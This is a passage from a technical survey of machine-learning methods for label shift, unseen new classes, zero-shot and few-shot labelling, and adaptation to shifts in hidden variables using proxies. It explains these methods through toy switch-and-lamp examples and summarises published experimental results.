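The main alternative to the confusion matrix looks for the label proportions that make the observed target inputs most probable. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published the usual algorithm in 2002. It goes as follows:

1. Start with the source proportions as the current guess.
2. Adjust each target case's probabilities to the current guess, using the formula above.
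3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target cases. The result is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the example, the guess for the share of positives starts at 10%, moves to 19%, 29%, 38% and 44%, and settles at 50%.

Garg and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood method finds the right proportions, given enough data, if the confusion matrix has an inverse and the predictor is calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities are correct on average, so that 30% of the cases given a 30% chance are positive. Neural networks are usually overconfident, and with their raw outputs the maximum-likelihood method does worse than the method based on the confusion matrix. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) showed that the maximum-likelihood method does better if the network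 is first recalibrated on held-back source data, with one overall adjustment to its confidence and a separate one for each class.

After this repair, the squared error in experiments by Garg and colleagues was 2 to 10 times lower than with the confusion matrix, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the advantage to information that the confusion matrix discards, since it counts a patient with a 51% chance of disease the same as one with a 99% chance.

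Zhang and colleagues have since proposed a method that needs less exact calibration. It counts the labels of the most confident predictions, then works through the remaining cases from most to least confident. For each case, it adjusts the predicted probabilities using the counts so far, then adds the most likely label to the count. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method gave consistently better estimates than the maximum-likelihood algorithm. However, both datasets are easy and the shifts were artificial. The method also assumes that confident predictions are almost always right, which is less safe when the appearance of a class has changed.

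The same equations can also recover the proportions of hidden groups, given suitable measurements of them.

### A new class without a description

These methods give wrong estimates without warning when the target contains a class that the source lacks. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy, 20% have the known disease and 20% have a new one. If the test flags 90% of patients with either disease and 20% of healthy patients, it flags 48% of patients overall. The formula then puts the prevalence of the known disease at 40%, because it counts everyone with the new disease as a case of the known one.

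Adding the new class to the equations doesn't help by itself, because nobody knows what its inputs look like. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely the new class's share can vary as a result. For example, if 80% of target cases belong to known classes and 20% to a new one, half of the known cases could be relabelled as new. The new class would then have a share of 60%, and two thirds of its members would look exactly like members of the known classes. The inputs would be unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled data can rule this description out. Relabelling a different fraction of the known cases can give any share from 20% to almost 100%.

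An analyst can estimate a new class's share of the target data if there is a region of inputs where the known classes appear but the new class never does. Suppose there is one known class, and 30% of its inputs fall in such a region. If 24% of target inputs fall there, the known class makes up 0.24/0.30 = 80% of the target, and the new class makes up the other 20%. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance where the region is. Inputs from the new class can only raise this ratio in other regions, so the smallest ratio gives the known class's share, provided that a region without the new class exists.

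Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, extended this reasoning to several known classes. Their model, open-set label shift, combines label shift among the known classes with the arrival of one new class. They proved that the shares cannot be identified unless some region is free of the new class and the known classes are distinguishable within it. That isn't quite enough, because two different regions can both seem to qualify and give different answers. Either of two stronger conditions settles the matter:

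- Each known class has some inputs of its own, which neither the new class nor any other known class produces.
- The new class doesn't overlap with the known classes at all, and the known classes are distinguishable from one another.

Their method, PULSE, relies on the first condition. It trains a classifier on the source and treats the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to each class as that class's private region. PULSE uses these regions to estimate the relative proportions of the known classes in the target, then resamples the source to match. The target is then a mixture of the resampled source and the new class. PULSE trains a second classifier to separate the new class from the known ones by comparing source and target examples. Each training pass leaves out the target examples that look most like the source, and the fraction left out is the current estimate of the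 known classes' share of the target.

The researchers tested PULSE on seven datasets. In each dataset, they picked some classes at random and merged them into a single "new" class. The figures are percentages, except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy of ordinary classifier | Accuracy of PULSE | Error in the new class's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 67.1 | 86.1 | 0.8 |
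| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 46.6 | 63.4 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 32.0 | 58.0 | 5.4 |
| Newsgroups-20 (messages) | 39.3 | 62.2 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris (cell biology) | 33.8 | 87.8 | 5.8 |
| BreakHis (tumour tissue) | 70.0 | 79.1 | 5.4 |
| DermNet (skin disease) | 41.4 | 48.9 | 4.3 |

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from having a label for the new class. In Tabula Muris, the new class made up 64% of the target data, so a classifier limited to the old labels could not exceed 36% accuracy, and the ordinary classifier was already close to that. A method can also assign too many examples to the new class. On CIFAR-100, a method that treated each known class separately identified 99% of the new-class examples but classified only 23% of the known-class examples correctly.

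The researchers made each target by dividing up a single dataset, so the known classes looked the same in the target as in training. The experiments therefore test how well PULSE works when its main assumption is true.

### Letting the new class overlap with the old ones

Many ordinary distributions violate the condition that PULSE needs. Bell curves, for example, overlap everywhere. Liu and colleagues therefore drop the free region and restrict the shape of the new class instead. They assume that the density of every class k, including the new one, is a tilted version of one baseline density:

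f_k(x) = f₀(x) exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x)).

The baseline f₀ can have any shape. The features φ(x) are chosen in advance, and might be the inputs themselves or the output of a pretrained network. Normal distributions that differ only in their means satisfy this equation. The relabelling no longer works, because a new class that included some of the known ones would have a density that is a sum of several exponential terms, and no single exponential term equals such a sum. For the same reason, the model generally doesn't fit if the unfamiliar cases come from two new classes.

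An algorithm estimates the shares by repeating two steps. It guesses the label probabilities of the target cases, then refits the tilts with what amounts to an ordinary logistic regression. The method also gives confidence intervals for the shares, which Liu and colleagues believe are the first valid ones for this problem.

The 1,000 simulations used three known classes, a new class that made up 40% of the target, and data that fitted the model exactly. The estimates were off by 1% or less on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true share in 93% to 95% of runs. The typical error for the new class was 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE.

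The one real dataset describes 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges. Liu and colleagues removed the most expensive range from training and made it 40% of the target. They estimated its share at 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE came slightly closer, at 38.8%, but it badly misjudged the three known classes, estimating their shares at 11%, 13% and 37% when each was 20%. The new method classified 94.5% of phones correctly, compared with 78.9% for PULSE. A price range at the top of an ordered scale is an easy case for a model of smooth tilts, and one such dataset is weak evidence of how well the method would work on diseases or malware.

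### When the known classes change as well

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that conditions sufficient to identify a new class under label shift are no longer sufficient when the known classes also change in other ways. For example, if a hospital has a new scanner as well as patients with a new disease, an unfamiliar image may show a known disease that looks different on the new scanner.

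Many practical methods treat an input as new if its distance from the known classes exceeds a threshold. Ren, Guo and Yan (2026), in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, point out that examples of a known class can differ more from each other than from examples of a new class. For instance, a photograph of a dog may look more like a photograph of a wolf than like a sketch of a dog. They argue that distances are still informative within a small neighbourhood. Their method matches source points to target points while keeping the distances moved small, and leaves points unmatched if they would have to move too far. It then judges whether each target point is new by how much source data is matched to it. The method generally beat earlier ones on image benchmarks, but it still relies on an assumption about distances, though a weaker one.

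PULSE and the tilt model put everything unfamiliar into a single class. Sorting it into several classes is called class discovery, and the basic tool is clustering. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) applies clustering to the outputs of an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The encoder's training was contrastive, so it had learned to give similar numbers to altered copies of the same image and different numbers to different images. Alvandi and Rezaei sorted its outputs for CIFAR-10 into ten clusters without using labels, and the cluster averages were close enough to the real classes to serve as a rough classifier.

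However, the researchers told the algorithm to find ten clusters, and they needed the true labels to match each cluster to a class. Unlabelled animal photographs alone don't determine whether the new classes should be species or breeds.

### Scoring a label from its description

A description removes some of this ambiguity, because it connects the new label to things that the model has already learned. Early methods used attributes. To recognise a zebra without any pictures of zebras, such a system works in three steps:

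1. People write a table of classes and attributes. Zebras have stripes and hooves, horses have only hooves, and tigers have only stripes.
2. The system learns to detect each attribute from the classes that it does have, here horses and tigers.
3. For a new image, it combines the attribute probabilities into a score for every row of the table.

If the detectors give an image a 90% chance of stripes and an 80% chance of hooves, and we treat the two as independent, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for zebra, 0.18 for tiger and 0.08 for horse. The system therefore chooses "zebra", although no training image had that label. The weak point is the detectors, since a stripe detector trained only on tigers may detect orange fur instead.

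CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, replaced the handmade table with ordinary language. It and its successors, such as Google's SigLIP, learn from image–caption pairs collected from the internet. They train one encoder for images and one for text, so that an image and its caption end up close together. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, set out how such a model classifies. The user puts each candidate label into a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra", and the text encoder turns the phrase into a vector t_k. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector v. The score of each label is the cosine of the angle between the two,

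s_k = v · t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖),

and the label with the highest score wins. Adding a class means adding one phrase. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has no labelled examples of the class.

The model can only choose from the labels it is given, so when the right label is missing, it picks a wrong one, and the score is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Lin and colleagues give the example of a picture of an Alaskan dog that lies so close to the text "husky" that the wrong label gets a high score. They detect such errors better by comparing each picture with others of the predicted class. They fit a normal distribution to the image vectors of each class, using at least ten labelled images per class, and distrust a prediction if the new picture lies far from the centre of the predicted class's distribution.

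In tests on five datasets, this method raised a standard measure of error detection by 4% to 23% over the next best method. It also cut the share of undetected errors by 11% to 31%. But it needs labelled images to fit a curve for each class, and a class that is new to everyone has none.

### Dependence on pretraining data

"Zero-shot" means only that a model was given no labelled examples of a class. CLIP's training captions mention zebras many times, so the zebra is a new class for the attribute system but not for CLIP. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often each concept occurred in a model's pretraining data and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of that count. If going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 adds 5 points, gaining another 5 takes 10,000 examples in total.

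The main analysis excluded concepts with a count of zero. When a supplementary check included them, average accuracy was significantly lower on them than on the other concepts, especially very common ones. A concept's frequency in the pretraining data is therefore a useful warning sign of failure. Using it requires no target labels, but it does require access to the pretraining data, or at least a good idea of what is in it. The pattern holds across many concepts, but a rare class that looks like nothing else may still be easy to classify.

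### Learning a new label from a few examples

Examples can replace a description. A prompt for a language model might contain six customer messages, each followed by one of two invented labels, and then a seventh message without a label. The model computes the probability of each label as the next piece of text and outputs the more probable one. Its weights do not change, and the labels need not have had any meaning before the prompt.

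Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, trained a model called TAIL specifically for this kind of task. A frozen, pretrained encoder turns each example into a vector. TAIL attaches a label vector to it and processes the labelled examples together with the unlabelled one. For every training task, the label vectors are drawn at random from a large dictionary. The same vector may stand for "sparrow" in one task and "pneumonia" in the next, so TAIL can do well only by inferring from the examples what each vector currently stands for. Each task uses only a few dictionary entries, but random drawing trains them all. This makes it possible for TAIL to handle more classes at once than any training task contained, which is called label-space extrapolation.

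TAIL's training tasks had at most 5 classes, and the researchers tested it on tasks with up to 100, giving it one example of each class. Every method's accuracy fell as classes were added. TAIL was the most accurate up to about 70 classes, but beyond that two simpler methods were more accurate. One fits a linear classifier to the encoder's vectors, and the other assigns each input to the class with the nearest average vector. A version of TAIL trained on tasks with up to 50 classes stayed ahead throughout.

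Extrapolating to more labels was easier than extrapolating to unfamiliar material. With five classes and one example of each, TAIL's accuracy was 96% on bird species, 70% on blood cells, 48% on paintings, 37% on retinal scans and 22% on chest X-rays, compared with 20% for guessing. With five examples per class, its accuracy on the X-rays rose only to 24%, slightly below the linear classifier's 25%.

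The bird and painting datasets may share some classes with TAIL's training data, while the researchers chose the medical datasets to avoid any overlap. This difference only loosely supports the idea that success depends on familiar concepts, because results were better on blood cells than on paintings. The X-ray classes may also be hard to tell apart using a single image.

TAIL also classified film reviews and music, although its own training used only images. It relied on separately pretrained encoders for text and audio, and its accuracy depends heavily on encoder quality. Replacing the image encoder with a much weaker one reduced average one-example accuracy on the specialised datasets from about 67% to 53%.

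### Distance from the training classes

Alvandi and Rezaei try to express this dependence as a formula. In their theory, a contrastively trained encoder maps each class to a set of vectors, and a simple classifier represents the class by the set's centre. If no vector is longer than R and each class's centre moves by at most ε between pretraining and use, the movement changes the average loss by at most 2Rε for standard loss functions. For a class absent from pretraining, they measure the distance from its centre to the nearest weighted average of the pretraining centres. If the pretraining classes were horses and donkeys, this distance might be small for mules, but it would be large for chest X-rays.

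The printed bound subtracts the penalty 2Rε from the limit on the loss, which would mean that larger shifts give better guarantees. The derivation supports adding the penalty, and with that correction the guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance.

A weaker guarantee does not necessarily mean a larger error. A new class that lies far from all the others may be very easy to recognise once the classifier has a few examples from which to compute its centre. The greater risk may be a new class that lies very close to an old one, such as wolves when the classifier was trained on dogs.

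In the main experiments, Alvandi and Rezaei applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class centres moved further. These corruptions change the appearance of familiar classes, so the experiments do not show whether distance also predicts errors on classes absent from the encoder's training data.

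## Correcting for a shifted hidden variable through related measurements

Latent shift works like label shift, with the hidden variable U in place of the label. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use this parallel to derive the correct predictor for the target. They start from an average over the hidden conditions,

Q(Y | x) = Σᵤ Q(Y | x, u) Q(u | x),

and replace the unknown target quantities with source quantities:

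1. Given U, the relationship between inputs and labels does not change, so Q(Y | x, u) = P(Y | x, u).
2. By Bayes' rule, Q(u | x) = Q(x | u) Q(u) / Q(x). The inputs also keep their distribution given U, so Q(x | u) = P(x | u).
3. By Bayes' rule in the source, P(x | u) = P(u | x) P(x) / P(u).

The factor P(x)/Q(x) is the same for every u, so it affects only the overall scale. What remains is the adjustment formula,

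Q(Y | x) ∝ Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) P(u | x) Q(u)/P(u),

after which we rescale the results so that the probabilities of all labels add up to 1. Only the ratio Q(u)/P(u) depends on the target, so moving to another target takes a new estimate of that ratio and no retraining.

In this example, the switch also biases the coin, so X is 1 in 80% of cases when the switch is on and 20% when it is off. As before, Y equals X when the switch is off and 1 − X when it is on, and the share of cases with the switch on rises from 10% to 70%.

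| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| X is 1 | 26% | 62% |
| Y is 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Y is 1, among cases where X is 1 | 69% | 10% |

Among source cases where X is 1, the switch is off in 69% and on in 31%. The formula multiplies the first share by 0.3/0.9 and the second by 0.7/0.1, giving 0.23 and 2.15. After rescaling, the switch has a 10% chance of being off, so Y has a 10% chance of being 1.

Both standard corrections get this wrong. A covariate-shift correction keeps the source figure of 69%, and a label-shift correction does worse. The best source predictor copies X, and the share of 1s it predicts rises from 26% to 62%. The confusion-matrix method attributes this rise to a change in the labels, estimates that 65% of them are now 1, and raises the 69% to 94%. Given the true label proportions, which have not changed, the label-shift correction would leave the figure at 69%.

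A label-shift correction multiplies every hidden condition's contribution to a label by the same number, Q(Y)/P(Y), but the correct multiplier for each condition u is Q(u)/P(u). The two agree in special cases, such as when the hidden variable U is the label itself.

### When the inputs carry no trace of U

To estimate the ratios, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues sort the inputs into categories with some function f and compare how common each category is in source and target:

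Q(f(X) = i) / P(f(X) = i) = Σᵤ P(u | f(X) = i) Q(u)/P(u).

The left side comes from counting inputs. If somebody recorded U in the source, the probabilities P(u | f(X) = i) come from source data, and only the ratios are unknown. For example, a hospital may collect demographic details for training but not have them in daily use. A unique solution requires as many independent equations as there are hidden conditions. The biased coin gives two equations for two conditions, and their solution is the pair of ratios used above.

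With the original fair coin, X is independent of U, so P(u | f(X) = i) equals P(u) for every category. The left side is always 1, and every equation reduces to 1 = Σᵤ Q(u). Any set of proportions satisfies that, so the equations no longer have a unique solution, whatever f we choose.

A proxy can supply the missing equation. Suppose a lamp with a loose connection to the switch is lit in 80% of cases with the switch on and in 20% of cases with it off. In the source, the lamp is lit 26% of the time. In the target, it is lit 62% of the time. If the switch is on in a share π of target cases, then

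0.62 = 0.80π + 0.20(1 − π),

so π = 70%, and reversing the rule is right 70% of the time. Somebody who reads the lamp for each individual case can do better still. Reversing X when the lamp is lit and copying it otherwise is right 80% of the time.

The calculation requires lamp readings from the target as well, because readings from the training period don't show how often the switch is on now. It also requires knowing how reliable the lamp is, which is easy to measure only if somebody can see the switch.

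### Recovering hidden groups from concepts and proxies

When nobody recorded U even in the source, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two extra measurements from the source. One is a proxy W, which in the diagram depends only on U. The other is a concept C, a variable that carries all of X's direct influence on Y. In their hospital example, X is the raw health record, C is a doctor's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread, and W might be the patient's region.

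For measurements that fall into a limited number of categories, the method works as follows:

1. Take the source patients with one particular summary c, and tabulate them with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of W. Call this table A.
2. Make a second table, B, that counts only those patients who also have the disease. Each hidden group contributes to B exactly what it contributed to A, multiplied by its own disease rate P(y | c, u).
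3. Treat the tables as matrices and compute A⁻¹B. Its eigenvalues are the groups' disease rates, and its eigenvectors give P(W | u), the reliability of the proxy.
4. Use P(W | u) to solve linear equations for the other terms in the adjustment formula.

The groups come out in an arbitrary order, which is harmless because the formula sums over them. Four conditions guarantee a unique answer:

- U has a finite number of values, k, and X and W each have at least k.
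- The matrices that link U to the observed variables have rank k. For the proxy, this means that no group's distribution of W is a weighted combination of the others'.
- Any two groups differ in P(Y | C, u), since otherwise their eigenvalues coincide.
- Every group in the target also occurs in the source.

The method then needs only inputs from the target, but those inputs must be informative about U, so it fails on the fair coin. It also fails if X affects Y other than through C.

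Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated data. In the main comparison, the hidden variable was 1 in 10% of source cases and 90% of target cases. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | AUROC in the target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.686 |
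| Covariate-shift weights | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weights, with the true label proportions | 0.685 |
| Confusion-matrix method | 0.679 |
| Hidden groups estimated with C and W | 0.813 |
| Adjustment formula, with U known | 0.917 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.919 |

The formula itself closes almost the whole gap, and most of the remaining loss comes from estimating U. The estimate in the table came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few hidden values and then reconstructs the data from them. The researchers built the causal diagram into its structure. An autoencoder without that structure scored 0.673, no better than ordinary training. A version of the eigenvalue method for continuous data did worse than ordinary training when the proxy was very noisy.

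Reconstructing the data hurts accuracy when the inputs are large. In *Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations*, Walker, Gretton and Sahani (2023) added irrelevant random numbers to simulated inputs, and the autoencoder's accuracy fell to that of ordinary training. Their own model stayed accurate. It does not reconstruct X or W, and keeps only the information that each shares with the other variables through U. In a second test, they used CIFAR-10 photographs as both inputs and proxies, with invented links between the image classes, U and the label. The model adapted to the shift when it had enough training data, but they compared it only with ordinary training.

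### Predicting without recovering the hidden variable

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, bypass the hidden groups altogether. They look for a bridge function m(w, x), which assigns a number to each combination of proxy and input. Its average over the proxy must give the correct prediction in every source r:

E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) P_r(w | x).

The fair coin and the lamp show why this takes more than one source. In the original source, the lamp is lit 26% of the time and "Y equals X" is right 90% of the time, so the only requirement is

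0.90 = 0.26 m(lit) + 0.74 m(unlit).

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation, including the rule's success rates in the source, which are 69% when the lamp is lit and 97% when it is not. Their average, weighted by how often the lamp is lit in the target, predicts an accuracy of 80%, but the true accuracy is 30%. The prediction is wrong because the probability that the switch is on when the lamp is lit depends on how often the switch is on overall.

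Now add a second source, where the switch is on in 30% of cases. The lamp is lit 38% of the time there, and the rule is right 70% of the time. This gives a second equation, and the only solution to both is m(lit) = −1/3 and m(unlit) = 4/3. These numbers are not probabilities, but they give the right answer in the target:

0.62 × (−1/3) + 0.38 × (4/3) = 0.30.

Nothing in this calculation uses the position of the switch or the reliability of the lamp.

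In general, there must be at least as many sources as U has values, and the proportions of those values must differ enough between sources. The proxy must also have at least as many values as U, and its distributions under the different values of U must be linearly independent. If U is continuous, no finite number of sources guarantees an exact answer, although Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink as sources are added. When a concept variable is available, a single source is enough, because different inputs with the same concept take the place of different sources, but the concept and the proxy must then also be measured in the target.

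For images and other continuous data, Tsai and colleagues estimate the bridge function in two stages. They first use one batch of source data to learn how the proxy is distributed for a given input in each source. They then use another batch to find the bridge function whose average over that distribution best predicts the label, with a penalty on complicated functions. Both stages use kernel regression, which builds a function from similarities to the training examples. To adapt to the target, they relearn the proxy's distribution from unlabelled target data and average the same bridge function over it. They can then predict a new case's label from its input alone.

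On the simulated task from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the bridge method's performance stayed nearly constant as the share of cases with U equal to 1 rose from 10% to 90%, while the earlier methods got worse. The bridge method had the advantage of concept and proxy measurements from the target, but giving the target proxy to the earlier eigenvalue method didn't improve its results. The bridge method also performed nearly as well as a model trained on target labels in a semi-synthetic task with small drawings of shapes, where the hidden variable was the shapes' rotation angle.

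On three further simulated tasks, each with three sources and no concept variable, the bridge method's AUROC was 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857, compared with 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848 for ordinary training on the pooled sources. The gain on the third task was small, and competing adaptation methods did no better than ordinary training on that task.

The test closest to practice used real chest X-rays, and the task was to recognise those without abnormalities. Tsai and colleagues created the shift by resampling. In the source, 10% of the women and 90% of the men had a clear X-ray, and these shares changed in the target. The proxy was the patient's age. When the radiologist's report served as the concept, adaptation recovered much of the lost performance. However, the labels were derived from the reports, so having the target's reports is close to having its labels. Without the reports, and with two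 sources whose shares were 10% and 20%, adaptation failed. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources may have been too few or too similar.

### Similar sources and small errors

The coin example shows the same weakness. Suppose the switch is on in 10% of cases in one source and 12% in the other, so the true lamp rates are 26% and 27.2%. If chance raises the second measured rate to 27.8%, a typical error for a sample of 5,000, the accuracy forecast for the target rises from 30% to 50%.

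Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, measured this sensitivity in simulations. Their method estimates the effect of setting X to a chosen value, which can differ from a prediction based on an X that someone merely observes. In return, the target data need contain only the proxy:

Q(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x) P(W | E, x)† Q(W),

where E indexes the sources and † marks a generalised matrix inverse. The formula finds the weights on the sources that reproduce the target's proxy distribution, then applies those weights to the outcomes. For the sources with the switch on in 10% and 30% of cases, the weights are −2 and 3, since −2 × 26% + 3 × 38% = 62%. The same weights give the rule's accuracy: −2 × 90% + 3 × 70% = 30%. The estimates became less accurate as the proxy matrix came closer to having no inverse. An analyst can compute that closeness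 from the data, which makes it a useful warning sign.

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues also tested the method on real data, estimating how often users of the travel site Expedia click on a hotel when it appears at the top of the search results. Popular features, such as a central location, can affect both a hotel's position and its clicks, so the researchers used price as a proxy for them. Expedia had ranked hotels at random for some searches, and the researchers used those searches to measure the true effect. With 25 hotels as sources and 18 as targets, the method's average error was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for pooling the sources without adjustment. That is a modest gain, measured on 18 hotels, and much smaller than the gains in most of the simulations.

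### One expert for each hidden condition

Measuring a proxy in the target is often impractical. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, require either a proxy or several sources during training, but no concept variable and no target data of any kind until the model is in use. Their training has two steps:

1. A network estimates the probability of each hidden condition from the input. It learns to do this by predicting the proxy through a narrow intermediate layer, P(w | x) = Σᵤ P(w | u) P(u | x).
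2. A second network has a separate output layer, or "expert", for each hidden condition. Its prediction is the average of the experts, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.

The confusion-matrix method estimates the new proportions of U from a batch of unlabelled target inputs, and the adjustment formula then changes the weights on the experts but not the experts themselves. The method assumes that every value of U in the target also occurred in the source, because a hidden condition that never occurred in training has no expert.

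Many combinations of P(w | u) and P(u | x) fit the source data equally well. To choose among them, Prashant and colleagues assume that each hidden condition is almost certain given some inputs. If every condition has a probability of at least η for at least one input, the error in the estimated probabilities is at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which approaches 0 as η approaches 1. The fair coin violates this assumption even with the lamp, because the probability that the switch is on is at most 10% for every value of X.

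Prashant and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for inputs with many features, because η approaches 1 as the number of features grows. Their proof requires each additional feature to add information about U, so adding irrelevant features would not help. But if the inputs revealed U completely, P(Y | X) would not change, and a predictor that had learned it well would need no correction. The method is most useful when some inputs reveal U and many others leave it uncertain.

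In a simulation with three hidden conditions and one proxy, the mixture of experts was 90% accurate in the target, compared with 48% for ordinary training and 52% for the best competing method. The gains were smaller on data from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. For the first three tasks below, the researchers resampled the data so that a hidden group made up 5% of the source and 95% of the target. For the last two, they built the sources and the target from different mixtures of states. The figures are percentages of correct predictions in the target.

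| Prediction task | Hidden variable | Ordinary training | Best other method | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | disability | 67.0 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| Public health insurance | age group | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | state | 55.2 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
| Income | state | 80.5 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Same address a year ago | state | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

Only the employment task had real proxies, such as public insurance coverage. For insurance and commuting, the researchers generated a proxy that agreed with the hidden variable 80% and 95% of the time. The largest gain over ordinary training came with an artificial, nearly perfect proxy. For the last two tasks, they picked states where a model trained in California did especially badly at predicting income. Some competing methods had an advantage because they were given the true hidden groups during training.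 The bridge method was given random noise in place of the measurements it lacked, and at most 5,000 training examples because of its memory needs, so these results are a poor guide to how it would do when its assumptions hold.

### Hidden values that the proxy cannot tell apart

Suppose the switch has two "on" positions, A and B, and the lamp is lit 80% of the time in both. No amount of data on the lamp can distinguish A from B, so the rank condition on the proxy fails. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) group such values into what they call a latent equivalence class. Here the classes are {off} and {A, B}.

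The proxy's distribution in any environment is then a mixture with one component per group:

P(w | x, z) = Σⱼ πⱼ(x, z) Pⱼ(w),

where z is the environment and πⱼ is the share of group j. Now make a matrix of these shares, with a row for each source and a column for each group. If its rank equals the number of groups, the target's shares are a weighted combination of the sources' shares. Several bridge functions may fit the sources, but all of them give the same prediction for the target. With three hidden values in two groups, two sufficiently different sources can be enough where the earlier theory asks for three.

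A unique prediction can still be wrong. Suppose the switch has two "on" positions, A and B, where Y equals 1 − X in A and X in B, and A accounts for four fifths of the "on" cases in both sources. If the switch is on in 10% of cases in one source and 30% in the other, the rule "Y equals X" is right 92% and 76% of the time. When the lamp is lit in 62% of target cases, every bridge function predicts that the rule will be right 44% of the time there. That is correct if A still accounts for four fifths of the "on" cases. If A accounts for only one fifth, the rule is right 86% of the time, but the lamp and the inputs look the same as before.

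Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the proxy cannot detect the differences that matter for the label. Their formal condition, that some bridge function fits the sources, doesn't rule this out, because such a function always exists when there are as many sources as groups and the rank condition holds. The prediction is safe only if the values within a group have the same effect on the label or keep the same relative proportions.

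Proxies can be expensive to collect, for instance when an expert has to inspect each case, so the researchers also propose an algorithm, PQAL, for choosing which ones to collect. It starts with a bridge function fitted to the sources. In each round, it picks the five candidate cases for which its estimate of the proxy's distribution is most uncertain. High uncertainty suggests that a case comes from an environment unlike those already sampled, and the rank condition requires environments that differ. The expert supplies a proxy for all five cases and a label for two of them. PQAL then updates the proxy distributions and adjusts the bridge function to fit the new labels while keeping it close to its original form.

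The experiments used two sources and 60 queries, so the algorithm received about 24 labels. The table gives the mean squared error at the largest of five degrees of shift.

| Data | Ordinary training with a few target labels | Bridge method of Tsai and colleagues | PQAL | Model given all the candidates' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
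| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Drawings of shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Census survey | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

On the discrete-proxy data, the mixture of experts had an error of 0.473. At the smallest shift, a simpler method beat PQAL on three of the five datasets. In a separate test on the two simulated datasets, choosing cases by uncertainty gave lower errors than choosing them at random.

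In the infant health and census data, the inputs and environments are real, but the researchers generated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome. PQAL had target labels that the bridge method lacked, so the comparison does not show how much of PQAL's advantage comes from better use of proxies. These results also do not test the theorem, because the discrete proxy's four values created four groups, and two sources cannot satisfy the rank condition for four groups.

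### A broken lamp

All these methods assume that the proxy responds to U the same way in the target as in the source. Suppose the switch is still on in only 10% of cases, but when it is off, a fault makes the lamp light up 60% of the time instead of 20%. The lamp is then lit 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 62% of the time, the same as a working lamp would be if the switch were on in 70% of cases. An operator who trusts the lamp will reverse a rule that was still 90% accurate, reducing accuracy to 10%.

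Unlabelled target data can refute the assumption in extreme cases, such as when the lamp is lit more than 80% of the time, which a working lamp could never be. Analysts can also check whether the sources differ enough for a stable estimate. But they cannot confirm that the lamp still works, or that every hidden condition in the target occurred in the source. Even complete source labels would not generally establish that the proxy depends only on U, or that a concept carries all of the inputs' influence. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that testing such claims would typically require observing U.

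Checking 20 target labels can still reveal a mistake this large, because the reversed rule should be wrong on about 6 of them if the lamp works and about 18 if it is broken.

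## Prediction from variables that were never measured together

A variable missing from the source data may have been recorded in another dataset that lacks the label. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, give the example of two medical laboratories. Laboratory A, in a hospital, records patients' lifestyle (X1), a blood test (X2) and whether they have a disease (Y). Laboratory B, which does research, runs the same blood test and sequences patients' genes (X3), but has no diagnoses. The task is to predict the disease from the blood test and the genes, although nobody has recorded genes and a diagnosis for the same patient.

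Guo and colleagues call this out-of-variable generalisation. No patient has a complete record, whereas in an ordinary missing-data problem some patients do, and their records show how the variables are related. The problem also differs from distribution shift because it remains even if both laboratories draw their patients from the same population, which is the case Guo and colleagues study.

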